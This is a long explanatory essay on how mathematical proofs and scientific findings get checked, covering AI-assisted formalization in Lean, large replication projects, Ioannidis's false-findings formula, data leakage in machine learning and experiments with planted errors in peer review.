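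Peter Scholze started the Liquid Tensor Experiment in December 2020 because he was not entirely sure of a proof he had written with Dustin Clausen. They needed the theorem as a foundation for treating analysis over the real numbers with algebraic tools. Scholze wrote that it was possibly his most important theorem and that he doubted anyone else had gone through the details. Johan Commelin led the volunteers who took up his challenge to verify the proof formally. They confirmed the part that worried Scholze within six months and finished the whole theorem in July 2022. They found no serious error, and Scholze said the work had taught him what made the proof work.

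Formalizing the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem took far less time. The theorem concerns a finite set A of equally long strings of 0s and 1s, which are added digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0. If the number of distinct sums of two members of A is at most K times the size of A, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than A cover A. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao posted a proof on 9 November 2023. Tao then divided it into small lemmas and charted how they depended on one another, and about 25 people completed the formal proof in Lean by 5 December. A contributor to such a project can prove one lemma without following the rest. The method suited this theorem particularly well because the paper was short and had modest prerequisites.

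### What AI has changed

In September 2025, the start-up Math, Inc. reported that its AI system, Gauss, had formalized a strong form of the prime number theorem in three weeks. Human experts had been making partial progress on the project for 18 months.

Gauss then formalized Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest packing of balls in eight dimensions. According to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Sidharth Hariharan, Viazovska and their colleagues had spent about two years on the same task. Math, Inc. shared some partial results with them, stopped communicating, and later returned with a complete proof. The team had set aside part of the work for an undergraduate's thesis. For the 24-dimensional result, by Viazovska and four co-authors, the company gave Gauss only the 17-page paper, and Gauss produced a formalization of about 120,000 lines.

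Others tried to formalize whole books. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 AI agents to formalize a graduate combinatorics textbook in one week, and estimated that it cost no more than the salaries of a human team. In *M2F*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) formalized 479 pages of analysis textbooks in about three weeks. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) also mentions Atlas, a Meta project that formalizes mathematical texts at scale.

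Research papers are harder to formalize than textbooks because they rely on results from other papers. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) produced machine-checked proofs of the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from a leading conference in theoretical computer science. For two of the seven, it also proved the earlier results they cited. For the others, it took some well-known theorems as axioms, so those proofs depend on the cited theorems being correct. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system for formalizing whole papers and evaluates it on 20 papers in mathematical optimization.

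The formal proof of Fermat's last theorem has no such gaps. Claude wrote it between 7 and 17 August 2026 from Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that people contributed the one-line statement of the theorem, some encouragement and occasional remarks about priorities. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working well together. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that charted all the intermediate statements, much as Tao had for his volunteers. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before others tried to prove it, which caught several false ones.

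Kevin Buzzard, whose project to formalize Fermat's last theorem has £1 million in funding over five years, compiled the code and confirmed that it checks out. On a machine with 96 processor cores, it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. He explains on Xena that his project continues. He had promised to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, and Claude's proof goes further. But he had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive guide to a more modern proof, and neither is finished. Anthropic says that most of Claude's code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

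| Formalization | Written source | Lines of formal proof | Lines per page | Time and labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem | 255 pages | 150,000 | 600 | 6 years, about 15 people |
| Kepler conjecture | 300 pages, plus programs | 500,000 | 1,700 | 11 years, 20 work-years |
| Combinatorics textbook | 500 pages | 130,000 | 260 | 1 week, 30,000 AI agents |
| Analysis textbooks | 479 pages | 154,000 | 320 | 3 weeks, AI agents |
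| Packing in 24 dimensions | 17 pages | 120,000 | 7,000 | AI system, given only the paper |
| Fermat's last theorem | 129 pages | 10.5 million | 81,000 | 11 days, dozens of AI agents |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 15,000 pages | 43.1 million | 2,900 | 24 days, dozens of AI agents |

The figure for Fermat leaves out 2.5 million lines of automatically generated boilerplate. Even so, 81,000 lines per page is misleading, because the 129 pages are Wiles's paper alone, whereas the formal proof includes most of what the paper relies on. Buzzard puts that literature at thousands of pages. If it were 3,000, the ratio would be 3,500 lines per page, close to the ratio for the classification. The textbooks have low ratios because they explain nearly everything themselves and build on material already in Mathlib. So no single ratio of formal to informal length will predict the size of the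 next project. AI agents don't seem to write shorter proofs than people do, but they have made length matter less.

The saving in money is harder to judge than the saving in time. Anthropic reports that the Fermat run used about six billion output tokens, the units of text that a language model writes. At an assumed price of $25 per million, these would cost $150,000, not counting failed attempts or the text the agents read. Buzzard wonders whether the company spent more than his £1 million. Either way, the scarce resource in his project and in Flyspeck was the time of people who understood both the mathematics and the proof assistant, and the Fermat run used very little of it.

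A formal proof can need maintenance after it is complete. When the treatment of limits in HOL Light's analysis library changed, somebody had to update Flyspeck's scripts. Thirteen million lines that few people have read will need similar maintenance if anyone wants to build on them.

### How long the wait has been

| Result | Announced | Accepted by experts | Formal proof | From announcement to formal proof |
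|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem | 1963 | 1963 | 2012 | 49 years |
| Four colour theorem | 1976 | 1977, with corrections up to 1989 | 2005 | 29 years |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 1983 | 2004, with a gap that nobody had noticed | 2026 | 43 years |
| Fermat's last theorem | 1993 | 1995 | 2026 | 33 years |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2006, without full certification | 2014 | 16 years |
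| abc conjecture (Mochizuki) | 2012 | disputed | none | – |
| Sphere packing, 8 and 24 dimensions | 2016 | 2017 | 2026 | 10 years |
| Liquid tensor theorem | about 2020 | author unsure until 2021 | 2022 | about 2 years |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem | November 2023 | 2025 | December 2023 | 26 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | 21 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | none |

Acceptance dates are approximate, and some are the year a journal published the proof. The last column mostly reflects how long people waited to start formalizing. For example, nobody could have formalized the odd order theorem in 1963, because proof assistants did not exist. The length of each project is more informative. It fell from 11 years for Flyspeck to 19 months for the Liquid Tensor Experiment and about three weeks for the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, all before AI systems did much of the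 formalization. Better libraries and organization explain part of the drop, as does the choice of easier theorems.

For most of the older results, formalization changed few minds. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of Fermat's last theorem, and he says mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about the mathematics from formalizing it. The exceptions were the Kepler conjecture, where the referees had given up, and the liquid tensor theorem, where the author did not expect anyone to check the proof. Formalization usually follows journal publication, but the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem had a formal proof well before it was published in a journal. The community needed only a day to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it arrived in Lean.

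### The errors that formalization has found

Besides the error in the main estimate, the Flyspeck team corrected hundreds of small errors. They also found a bug in the program that had listed the networks in 1998. By luck, the original calculation never ran the faulty lines, but the bug later left two networks out of a draft of the revised proof. If that draft had been published, readers could have found the gap only by recomputing the list.

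Other formalizers have found mistakes that matter to specialists. Sébastien Gouëzel was formalizing a 2013 theorem of Vladimir Shchur in hyperbolic geometry when he found a gap in the proof, and the two repaired it together. Tao formalized one of his own papers in 2023 and noticed that a formula in it divides by zero in one small case. In 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández, who were preparing background material for Buzzard's project, found a false step in the proof of a lemma in a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby. Crystalline cohomology, an important tool of modern number theory, relied on that lemma. Experts soon found a sound proof elsewhere in the literature.

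In each of these cases the main theorem survived, as it did in the classification. But people have mostly formalized theorems they already believed, often famous ones that other mathematicians had studied and used for years. An ordinary paper that three people have read may be less reliable. Buzzard is uneasy about parts of his own field, where some papers rely on results "known to the experts", and he expects machines to expose exactly what those papers take for granted. Estimating how often ordinary papers are wrong would require formalizing a sample picked by a fixed rule and reporting every failure, including those that may have occurred only because the AI system couldn't fill a legitimate gap. Until 2026 this was impractical on any scale.

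## Large replication studies in science

Since 2011, several large teams of scientists have chosen published findings by a rule set in advance, repeated the studies with new data and counted how many findings held up. By the usual standard, between about a third and two-thirds did. Nobody has yet done something similar for mathematics by formalizing a fixed sample of ordinary papers to see how many are wrong.

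### How a reviewed literature fills with false findings

Most of the papers these teams examined use a significance test to decide whether an effect exists. The test yields a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as striking as those observed if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. So even if a treatment does nothing, about one in twenty well-run studies will report an effect.

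That would do little harm if studies were large and journals published all of them. But many studies are small and have low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. Suppose the true correlation between two traits is 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a study of 40 people, the measured correlation has to reach 0.31 to be significant. Fewer than one study in four will reach 0.31, and those that do will overstate the true correlation by more than half.

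Selective publication then hides most of the studies that did not reach statistical significance. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) examined 3,066 results in 200 papers from well-known journals and estimated that 90% were significant. Without selection, a rate that high would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and nearly every study to be large enough to show it.

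Flexible analysis adds to the problem. Researchers have to decide which participants to exclude, which outcome to emphasize and which background variables to adjust for. Someone who tries five independent analyses of pure noise has a 23% chance of at least one significant result, though analyses of the same data usually overlap, which lowers the figure. A researcher may, without any dishonesty, settle on an analysis after seeing which one gives a clear answer. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of published results jumps just past the threshold for significance, and that the jump disappeared when other researchers reanalysed the same data. Either selective publication or flexible analysis could have caused the original jump.

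A referee who reads one paper at a time can't see unpublished studies or discarded analyses, because they are not in the manuscript.

### Ioannidis's formula

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the share of positive findings that are true, which he called the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

Here R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those a field tests. The false positive rate α, usually 0.05, is the probability that a study reports an effect where there is none. The false negative rate β is the probability that it misses a real effect, so 1 − β is the power. For every false hypothesis tested, the field produces on average α false positives and (1 − β)R true positives. The formula divides the true positives by all the positives.

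If large clinical trials test treatments that have an even chance of working (R = 1) and have 80% power, the PPV is 0.8 / 0.85, or 94%. If small exploratory studies have 20% power in a field with one true hypothesis for every ten false ones (R = 0.1), the PPV is 0.02 / 0.07, or 29%. Even if no researcher in that field did anything wrong, about seven in ten of its positive findings would be false.

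Ioannidis then added a bias term, u, for the share of analyses that researchers report as positive when they should have come out negative. With u = 0.1, the figure for the clinical trials falls from 94% to 85%. With u = 0.2, the figure for the exploratory studies falls from 29% to 13%. Competition between teams also makes false findings more likely. If ten teams independently test the same false hypothesis, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a significant result, and readers may hear only about that one. The same problem arises when a single team or AI system runs ten versions of an experiment and reports the best.

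The formula is elementary probability. Ioannidis's conclusion also requires most research to resemble the exploratory studies more than the clinical trials, and critics attacked that assumption. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected that nobody can know how many of a field's hypotheses are true before testing them. He added that Ioannidis relied on other published studies, most of which would be false if Ioannidis was right.

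Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but found the proof partly circular. They argued that the model weakens the evidence from every study so severely that none can provide more than modest support for an effect. The bias term does impose such a limit. As a study grows and both error rates shrink towards zero, the PPV approaches a maximum of R / (R + u), which is 33% when R = 0.1 and u = 0.2.

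Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85% depending on the type of study. Even without bias, he wrote, the PPV is probably below 50% for most research other than large studies and randomized trials. On the bias term the critics seem to have the better argument. Flexible analysis can easily turn a p-value of 0.10 into 0.04, but it can hardly produce one of a millionth, so a single value of u should not apply to both. (A flaw in the design, or fraud, could produce either.)

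*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains that the model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false. Many real effects are neither zero nor as large as the first paper claimed, so the number of "false" findings depends on the size below which an effect counts as no effect.

Genetics came close to Ioannidis's worst case. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. But the same arithmetic shows how much a second study helps. Suppose the exploratory field has produced 20 true findings and 50 false ones, and researchers repeat all 70 studies with 80% power. On average, 16 true findings and two or three false ones will pass, which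 raises the PPV from 29% to about 86%.

### The replication projects

The first large test came from psychology. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), by the Open Science Collaboration, drew its studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. To limit cherry-picking, the coordinators released articles in small batches, starting with the first 20 from each journal, and teams chose ones that matched their expertise. By default, teams repeated the last experiment in an article and tested one key result. They used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to review the plan. Teams took on 111 of the 158 eligible articles and finished 100 replications by the deadline.

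The share of statistically significant results fell from 97% in the original studies to 36% in the replications, and the average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The strength of the original evidence, such as a very low p-value, predicted successful replication better than the experience of the original or replicating team did.

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, argued that the project made three statistical errors and that its data were consistent with quite high reproducibility. Brian Nosek and 43 colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (2016) that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions but did not yet justify either. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and his co-authors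 welcomed this as an admission that the project gave no grounds for pessimism.

Colin Camerer and colleagues ran two smaller projects. In 2016 they repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, and 11 of them (61%) gave a significant effect in the original direction. In 2018 they repeated 21 social science experiments that *Nature* and *Science* had published between 2010 and 2015, and 13 (62%) succeeded. The replicated effects averaged 66% of their original size in the economics project and about half in the social science project.

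The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat laboratory research of the kind that precedes clinical trials. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and completed 50. The project never published a peer-reviewed plan for 106 of the others. It had plans for another 11 but did not start them, and it started 26 without finishing them.

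The original papers caused many of the difficulties. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for the team to write a protocol without asking the authors. Data were publicly available for four experiments, and for 68% the team got no data even after asking. For about a third of the experiments, the authors did not answer or were no help at all. Others were generous, but legal paperwork could still delay sharing. In one case the authors agreed to share a piece of engineered DNA, but the transfer agreement was still unsigned more than a year later, so the team had to make the DNA itself.

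Two-thirds of the experiments that the team started needed changes to the approved protocol, and the team could fully make the changes in only 41% of those cases. One experiment required at least 80% of a population of tumour cells to take up a gene. The team tried new cells and followed the original authors' suggestions, but never reached that level and gave up. This left the original claim untested rather than refuted. The failure might mean that the paper omitted an essential step, that the replicators made a mistake, or that the original procedure had never worked as described.

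*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 50 completed replication experiments, most of which tested several effects. Of the 97 positive effects reported numerically in the original papers, 43% were statistically significant in the same direction when replicated, compared with about 87% expected if the replications were consistent with the originals. The median effect size was 85% smaller in the replications than in the originals. Two drug companies, Bayer and Amgen, had earlier reported replication success rates of 25% and 11%, but they released too little detail for anyone to examine why the rates were so low.

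*Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) compares preclinical cancer research to a diagnostic test that picks out ideas worth trying on patients. The replication project suggests that this test produces many false positives. It is unclear how often the test rejects treatments that would have worked, because the team mostly repeated experiments that had reported positive results.

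The newest and broadest evidence comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers took part. For the replication part, Tyner and colleagues drew a random sample of papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started replicating 198 and finished 164. At the median, the replications had more than twice as many participants or observations as the originals. Of the 164 papers, 49% replicated. For another 40%, the replication showed no significant effect, and for 10% it showed a significant effect in a different direction.

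| Project | What the teams repeated | Significant in the original direction | Effect size compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 100 studies | 36% | 49% |
| Laboratory economics (2016) | 18 studies | 61% | 66% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 studies | 62% | 50% |
| Cancer biology (2021) | 97 positive effects | 43% | 15% |
| SCORE (2026) | 164 papers | 49% | 40% |

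The last column compares averages for the first three projects and medians for the other two. Psychology papers in SCORE also replicated 49% of the time, which suggests that the 36% found in 2015 was somewhat low for the field, though the journals and years differ. A rate of 49% still gives little support to the view that psychology's reproducibility is quite high. Differences between disciplines in SCORE were too small to distinguish from chance.

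All these samples have gaps that the organizers did not choose, because teams can repeat a questionnaire more easily than a decade-long survey or a study of macaques. Nobody knows whether the expensive studies would have replicated more or less often.

### Recalculating and reanalysing the same data

Some errors can be found by reanalysing a study's original data, without collecting the new data a replication needs. As part of SCORE, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues tried to recalculate the results of 600 papers for *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). Authors made their data available for only 24% of the papers. The team tested 145 papers, including some for which it rebuilt the dataset from public sources. It obtained exactly the reported numbers for 53% of these, and numbers within about 15% for 72%.

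In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) gave the data from each of 100 studies to at least five independent analysts, who chose their own methods to test one of the study's claims. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no clear effect and 2% found the opposite. But all the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. Analysts with more expertise were no more likely to agree with it, so incompetence is an unlikely explanation. Most of the original papers reported only one analysis, so readers could not have known how much the conclusion depended on it.

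Brodeur and colleagues organized teams to reproduce 110 recent articles in economics and political science. Many of the teams prepared for about three weeks and then met at one-day events called replication games. Teams spent an average of 13 working days in total. All the journals required authors to share data and code, and the teams reproduced 85% of the results. When the teams made other reasonable choices in the analysis, 72% of the significant results stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect hardly changed.

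The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Some had duplicated large numbers of observations, and others had mislabelled which people received the treatment. A study with such errors can still reproduce perfectly. The true proportion is probably higher, since many authors did not share the raw data or the code that cleaned it. Teams with more coding experience found more results that did not survive reanalysis, so how reliable a literature looks depends partly on who checks it.

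### What counts as a replication

Suppose an experiment on 50 people finds a correlation of 0.40, and a replication with 500 people finds 0.15. The new result is significant and in the same direction, so the replication succeeded by the most common standard. But the new result's 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 0.06 to 0.23. The original estimate is far outside that range, so the replication failed by a second standard. By a third, it succeeded, because the original interval runs from 0.14 to 0.61 and just includes the new estimate.

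The choice of standard changes the headline figure enormously. These are the rates for the positive, numerically reported effects in the cancer project:

| Standard for success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The replication effect is in the same direction | 79% |
| The two studies combined give a significant effect | 62% |
| The replication effect is one that the original result would predict, allowing for chance in both studies | 58% |
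| The replication effect is significant and in the same direction | 43% |
| The original effect lies within the replication's confidence interval | 18% |
| The replication effect is at least as large as the original | 3% |

Each standard has a weakness. Requiring only an effect in the same direction is too lenient, because chance alone would produce one half the time. Combining the two studies assumes that the original was unbiased, which is in doubt. Requiring an effect at least as large as the original is too strict, because even a perfectly accurate original would fail about half the time. In SCORE, 13 standards gave replication rates between 29% and 75%, so comparisons between fields or decades are meaningful only if they use the same standard.

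A failure by any of these standards doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the replication may have missed a real effect by chance. Replicators usually choose a sample large enough to detect the effect that the original paper reported, but that effect is often inflated. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 has only about a 27% chance of detecting one of 0.2. This is less of a concern for SCORE because most of its samples were large enough to reduce the risk.

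The replication may also have changed something that mattered. Tyner and colleagues ask how to repeat a 2009 study that showed Americans a picture of President Obama. A later team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why the picture had its effect, which the original authors may not have known.

This defence is easy to abuse after a replication fails. In the cancer project, reviewers raised no concern when they approved a plan that used some different cell lines because the original ones were not available. They objected to the difference only after the replication found no significant effect. They might have been right, but someone would have to test their explanation before using it to defend the original finding. Errington and colleagues listed it as a possible explanation and refused to label the result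 inconclusive.

A successful replication is not conclusive either. If the original study confused cause and effect, a faithful replication will repeat the mistake and get the same answer.

Readers can therefore learn little about any particular finding from these projects. Suppose a replication would confirm a true finding 90% of the time and a false one 2.5% of the time. One failure would then lower the chance that a finding is true from 50% to 9%, but only from 95% to 66% if other evidence had already made the finding that likely. A rate such as SCORE's 49% is a rough starting estimate for a typical paper from those journals, but a reader who wants to rely on one paper still needs to look at its design, the strength of its evidence and what else is known about the question.

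### How long correction takes

The psychology project published its results seven years after the original papers, and SCORE's came eight to 17 years after. These intervals mostly reflect when somebody decided to organize a project. The cancer project better shows how long checking takes. On average, 197 weeks (nearly four years) passed between the selection of a paper and the acceptance of its replication. Experimental work took 90 of those weeks, and the rest was spent on planning, preparation, writing up and peer review.

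Errors in influential papers can last as long even when checking them needs no laboratory. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026), which presents an AI system for reproducing published analyses, describes several cases. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth drops sharply once public debt exceeds 90% of national income. Governments and commentators cited this in debates over austerity. A critique published in 2014 traced the result to a spreadsheet error, missing data and an unusual way of weighting countries. Published critiques came seven years after a 2001 paper that linked legal abortion to lower crime, and 11 years after one on the economic legacy of colonialism. Critics often circulate drafts before publication, so specialists may have learned of the objections sooner.

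In medicine, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes reconstructed the calculations behind a set of genetic signatures that doctors hoped would show which chemotherapy suited which patient. They found mislabelled and misaligned samples, and published their analysis in 2009. The best-known of the original papers appeared in 2006, and the journal retracted it in 2011. Between those dates, researchers started clinical trials that used the signatures to assign treatments.

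Retraction is rare and fairly slow. Grant Steen, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang (2013) examined about 2,000 retracted biomedical articles and found that the average delay before retraction was 33 months. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) quote figures from an earlier study showing that journals and conferences have retracted only about 0.05% of AI and machine learning papers. Some of the retracted papers received several times as many citations after retraction as before.

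A failed replication has even less effect. Paul von Hippel (2022) tracked citations of 98 articles from the 2015 psychology project. Compared with a success, a failure reduced later citations by only 5% to 9%, too little to distinguish from no change. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. These counts suggest that most readers never heard about the failure, though they don't prove that readers still believed the findings, since a citation may be critical or incidental. The verification lag measures only the time until a correction is published, not the further time needed to correct the literature.

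### What the reforms have changed

Journals and funders responded to these problems mainly by requiring researchers to share data and to commit to a plan in advance. In the journals that Brodeur and colleagues studied, the share of papers with data and code attached rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021. Where a journal appointed a data editor to enforce its policy, much of the increase came within a year.

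Sharing data and code makes papers much easier to check. Miske and colleagues could reproduce results at least approximately for 88% of papers that came with both data and code, 73% of those that came with only data, and 38% of those whose dataset they had to rebuild. Careful authors may be more willing to share, so sharing may not explain all of the difference. However, Brodeur and colleagues found no clear relationship between providing raw data and the share of results that survived reanalysis.

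Preregistration means recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before collecting the data, which limits researchers' freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, when registration became compulsory, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of 25 afterwards. Other things changed over the same period, including the treatments tested, so registration may account for only part of the drop.

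A Registered Report goes further, because the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the outcome whatever it is, which also removes the incentive for selective publication. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of Registered Reports in psychology, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Some of this difference may arise because people choose the format for certain kinds of study, such as replications and risky ideas. The cancer project also used Registered Reports, and the journal *eLife* accepted 17 of the 18 replication studies that the team submitted, although many of them contradicted famous papers. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* then reported what had happened to the 11 papers whose replications the team never completed.

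It is harder to show that reformed research is more often true. A 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* seemed to show this. Four laboratories had used large samples, preregistration and open materials to discover new effects, and 86% of their replications succeeded. But the journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because it wrongly stated that all of its analyses were preregistered. In SCORE, papers from 2018 did not replicate significantly more often than those from 2009, though the sample was small for detecting a gradual trend and many of the reforms had barely begun by then.

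### Data leakage in machine learning

A machine learning experiment is a program, so in principle anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can run it again. Differences between laboratory mice or a change of president can't explain a failed check. Replications still fail in machine learning, and these failures are the most directly relevant to research about AI.

Researchers test a model on data it did not see in training to learn how it will do on new cases. Data leakage occurs when information from the test reaches the model beforehand. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions, but a fifth of the test questions also appeared in its training data and it has memorized the answers. It will score 68%, and anyone who reruns the code will get the same score.

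Leakage can be much less obvious than a duplicated question. A researcher might use the whole dataset to choose which variables to include, or predict an event from data recorded only after it happened. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) compiled reports of such errors affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields that use machine learning. They also re-examined studies that predict civil wars, in which complex models had seemed to beat older statistical methods by a wide margin. Once they corrected the errors, the advantage essentially vanished. Their survey covers only papers in which somebody had already found a problem, so it can't show how common leakage is.

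Hicsonmez and colleagues describe other bad practices that published code may not reveal. Some researchers stop training when the test score peaks, or leave difficult examples out of the test. Others train a model many times and report the best attempt. If chance alone moves a score by about one point between runs, the best of 20 runs will average nearly two points above the method's typical score, which in some areas would be enough to claim a new record. Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5% of them, and with 85% when the original authors helped. As in the cancer project, some of the failures may have come from missing details rather than false claims.

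Access to code had been improving for years, but Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading conferences they studied. Because companies often have commercial or security reasons for keeping code private, the researchers propose that authors submit their experiment logs and the model's raw outputs, so that a reviewer can at least recompute the score. In a small trial, this took experienced reviewers between five minutes and an hour per script. The check would catch mistakes in calculating or copying a number, but it would not reveal whether the model had trained on the test answers.

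## Experiments on how well people and AI systems catch errors

The replication projects count published findings that fail when somebody repeats the work, but they don't show which mistakes a referee could have spotted in the manuscript. To measure that, researchers have deliberately put mistakes into papers, sent the papers to reviewers and counted how many of the mistakes the reviewers reported. More recently, they have tested AI systems in the same way, as well as how well people judge answers from an AI system that knows more than they do.

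### Planted errors in medical papers

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues published a test of an emergency medicine journal's reviewers. They invented a clinical trial of a migraine treatment and wrote it up with 10 major and 13 minor errors. Of the 203 reviewers who sent in a report, 117 recommended rejection, 67 asked for revisions and 15 wanted to accept the paper. Those who rejected it found 39% of the major errors on average, compared with 17% for those who accepted it. About two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

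Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. According to Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), 221 people replied. The median reviewer commented on two of the weaknesses, nobody commented on more than five, and about one in six found none. The experiment tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference, and it didn't matter whether reviewers knew they were taking part in a study.

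In the largest of these experiments, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each containing nine major errors (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*). The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training after the first paper, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it had little effect. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* combines ten trials. Its evidence on error detection comes from a single trial, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7.

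A typical reviewer in these studies therefore found about 30% of the major errors. Journals usually ask more than one person, and three reviewers who each had an independent 30% chance of catching any given error would together catch 66%. But some errors are easier to see than others. If each reviewer had a 50% chance of catching each error in the easier half and a 10% chance for the rest, the average would still be 30%, but three reviewers would together catch only 57% of all the errors and 27% of the harder ones.

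A reviewer who finds few errors can still make a good decision, because someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to look for more. The error Schroter's reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. In Baxt's experiment, only 7% of the reviewers would have accepted the paper as it stood. Another third asked for revisions, which might have exposed the remaining problems.

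The percentages also depend on which errors the experimenters planted. Many planted errors contradict something else in the paper. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of AI reviewers, the experimenters changed a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5 in the abstract or introduction but left the correct figure in the results, so a reader could catch the error by comparing the two passages. Natural errors, such as the duplicated observations in some economics and political science papers, often create no such contradiction because every table draws on the same faulty data.

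Planted-error studies also test routine reviewing, not the scrutiny experts give a major claim. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent just under two hours on a paper. Experts checking a major claim may spend far longer, as Katz did on a single chapter of Wiles's proof, and the medical studies don't show how many errors those experts would miss.

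### Two committees, the same papers

The NeurIPS conference has twice given a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. Nobody planted errors in these papers, and most reviewers did not know which papers were in the experiment.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes a 2014 experiment in which two committees reviewed the same 166 conference papers and disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment, in which the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

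Much of the disagreement between reviewers was about taste, so it does not show that they overlook half of what matters. Two reviewers can agree that a theorem is correct and disagree about whether it is interesting. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the split decisions what had happened, and 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way.

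Errors did cause some of the splits. In a few cases one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The organizers rejected four papers that one committee had wanted to accept, judging that each had a fatal flaw. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the papers were eventually published. These six papers are a small share of the 203, but the count includes only flaws that somebody noticed.

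If both committees overlook the same error, their agreement counts as a success in the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence similarly point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would make perfectly consistent decisions that had nothing to do with quality.

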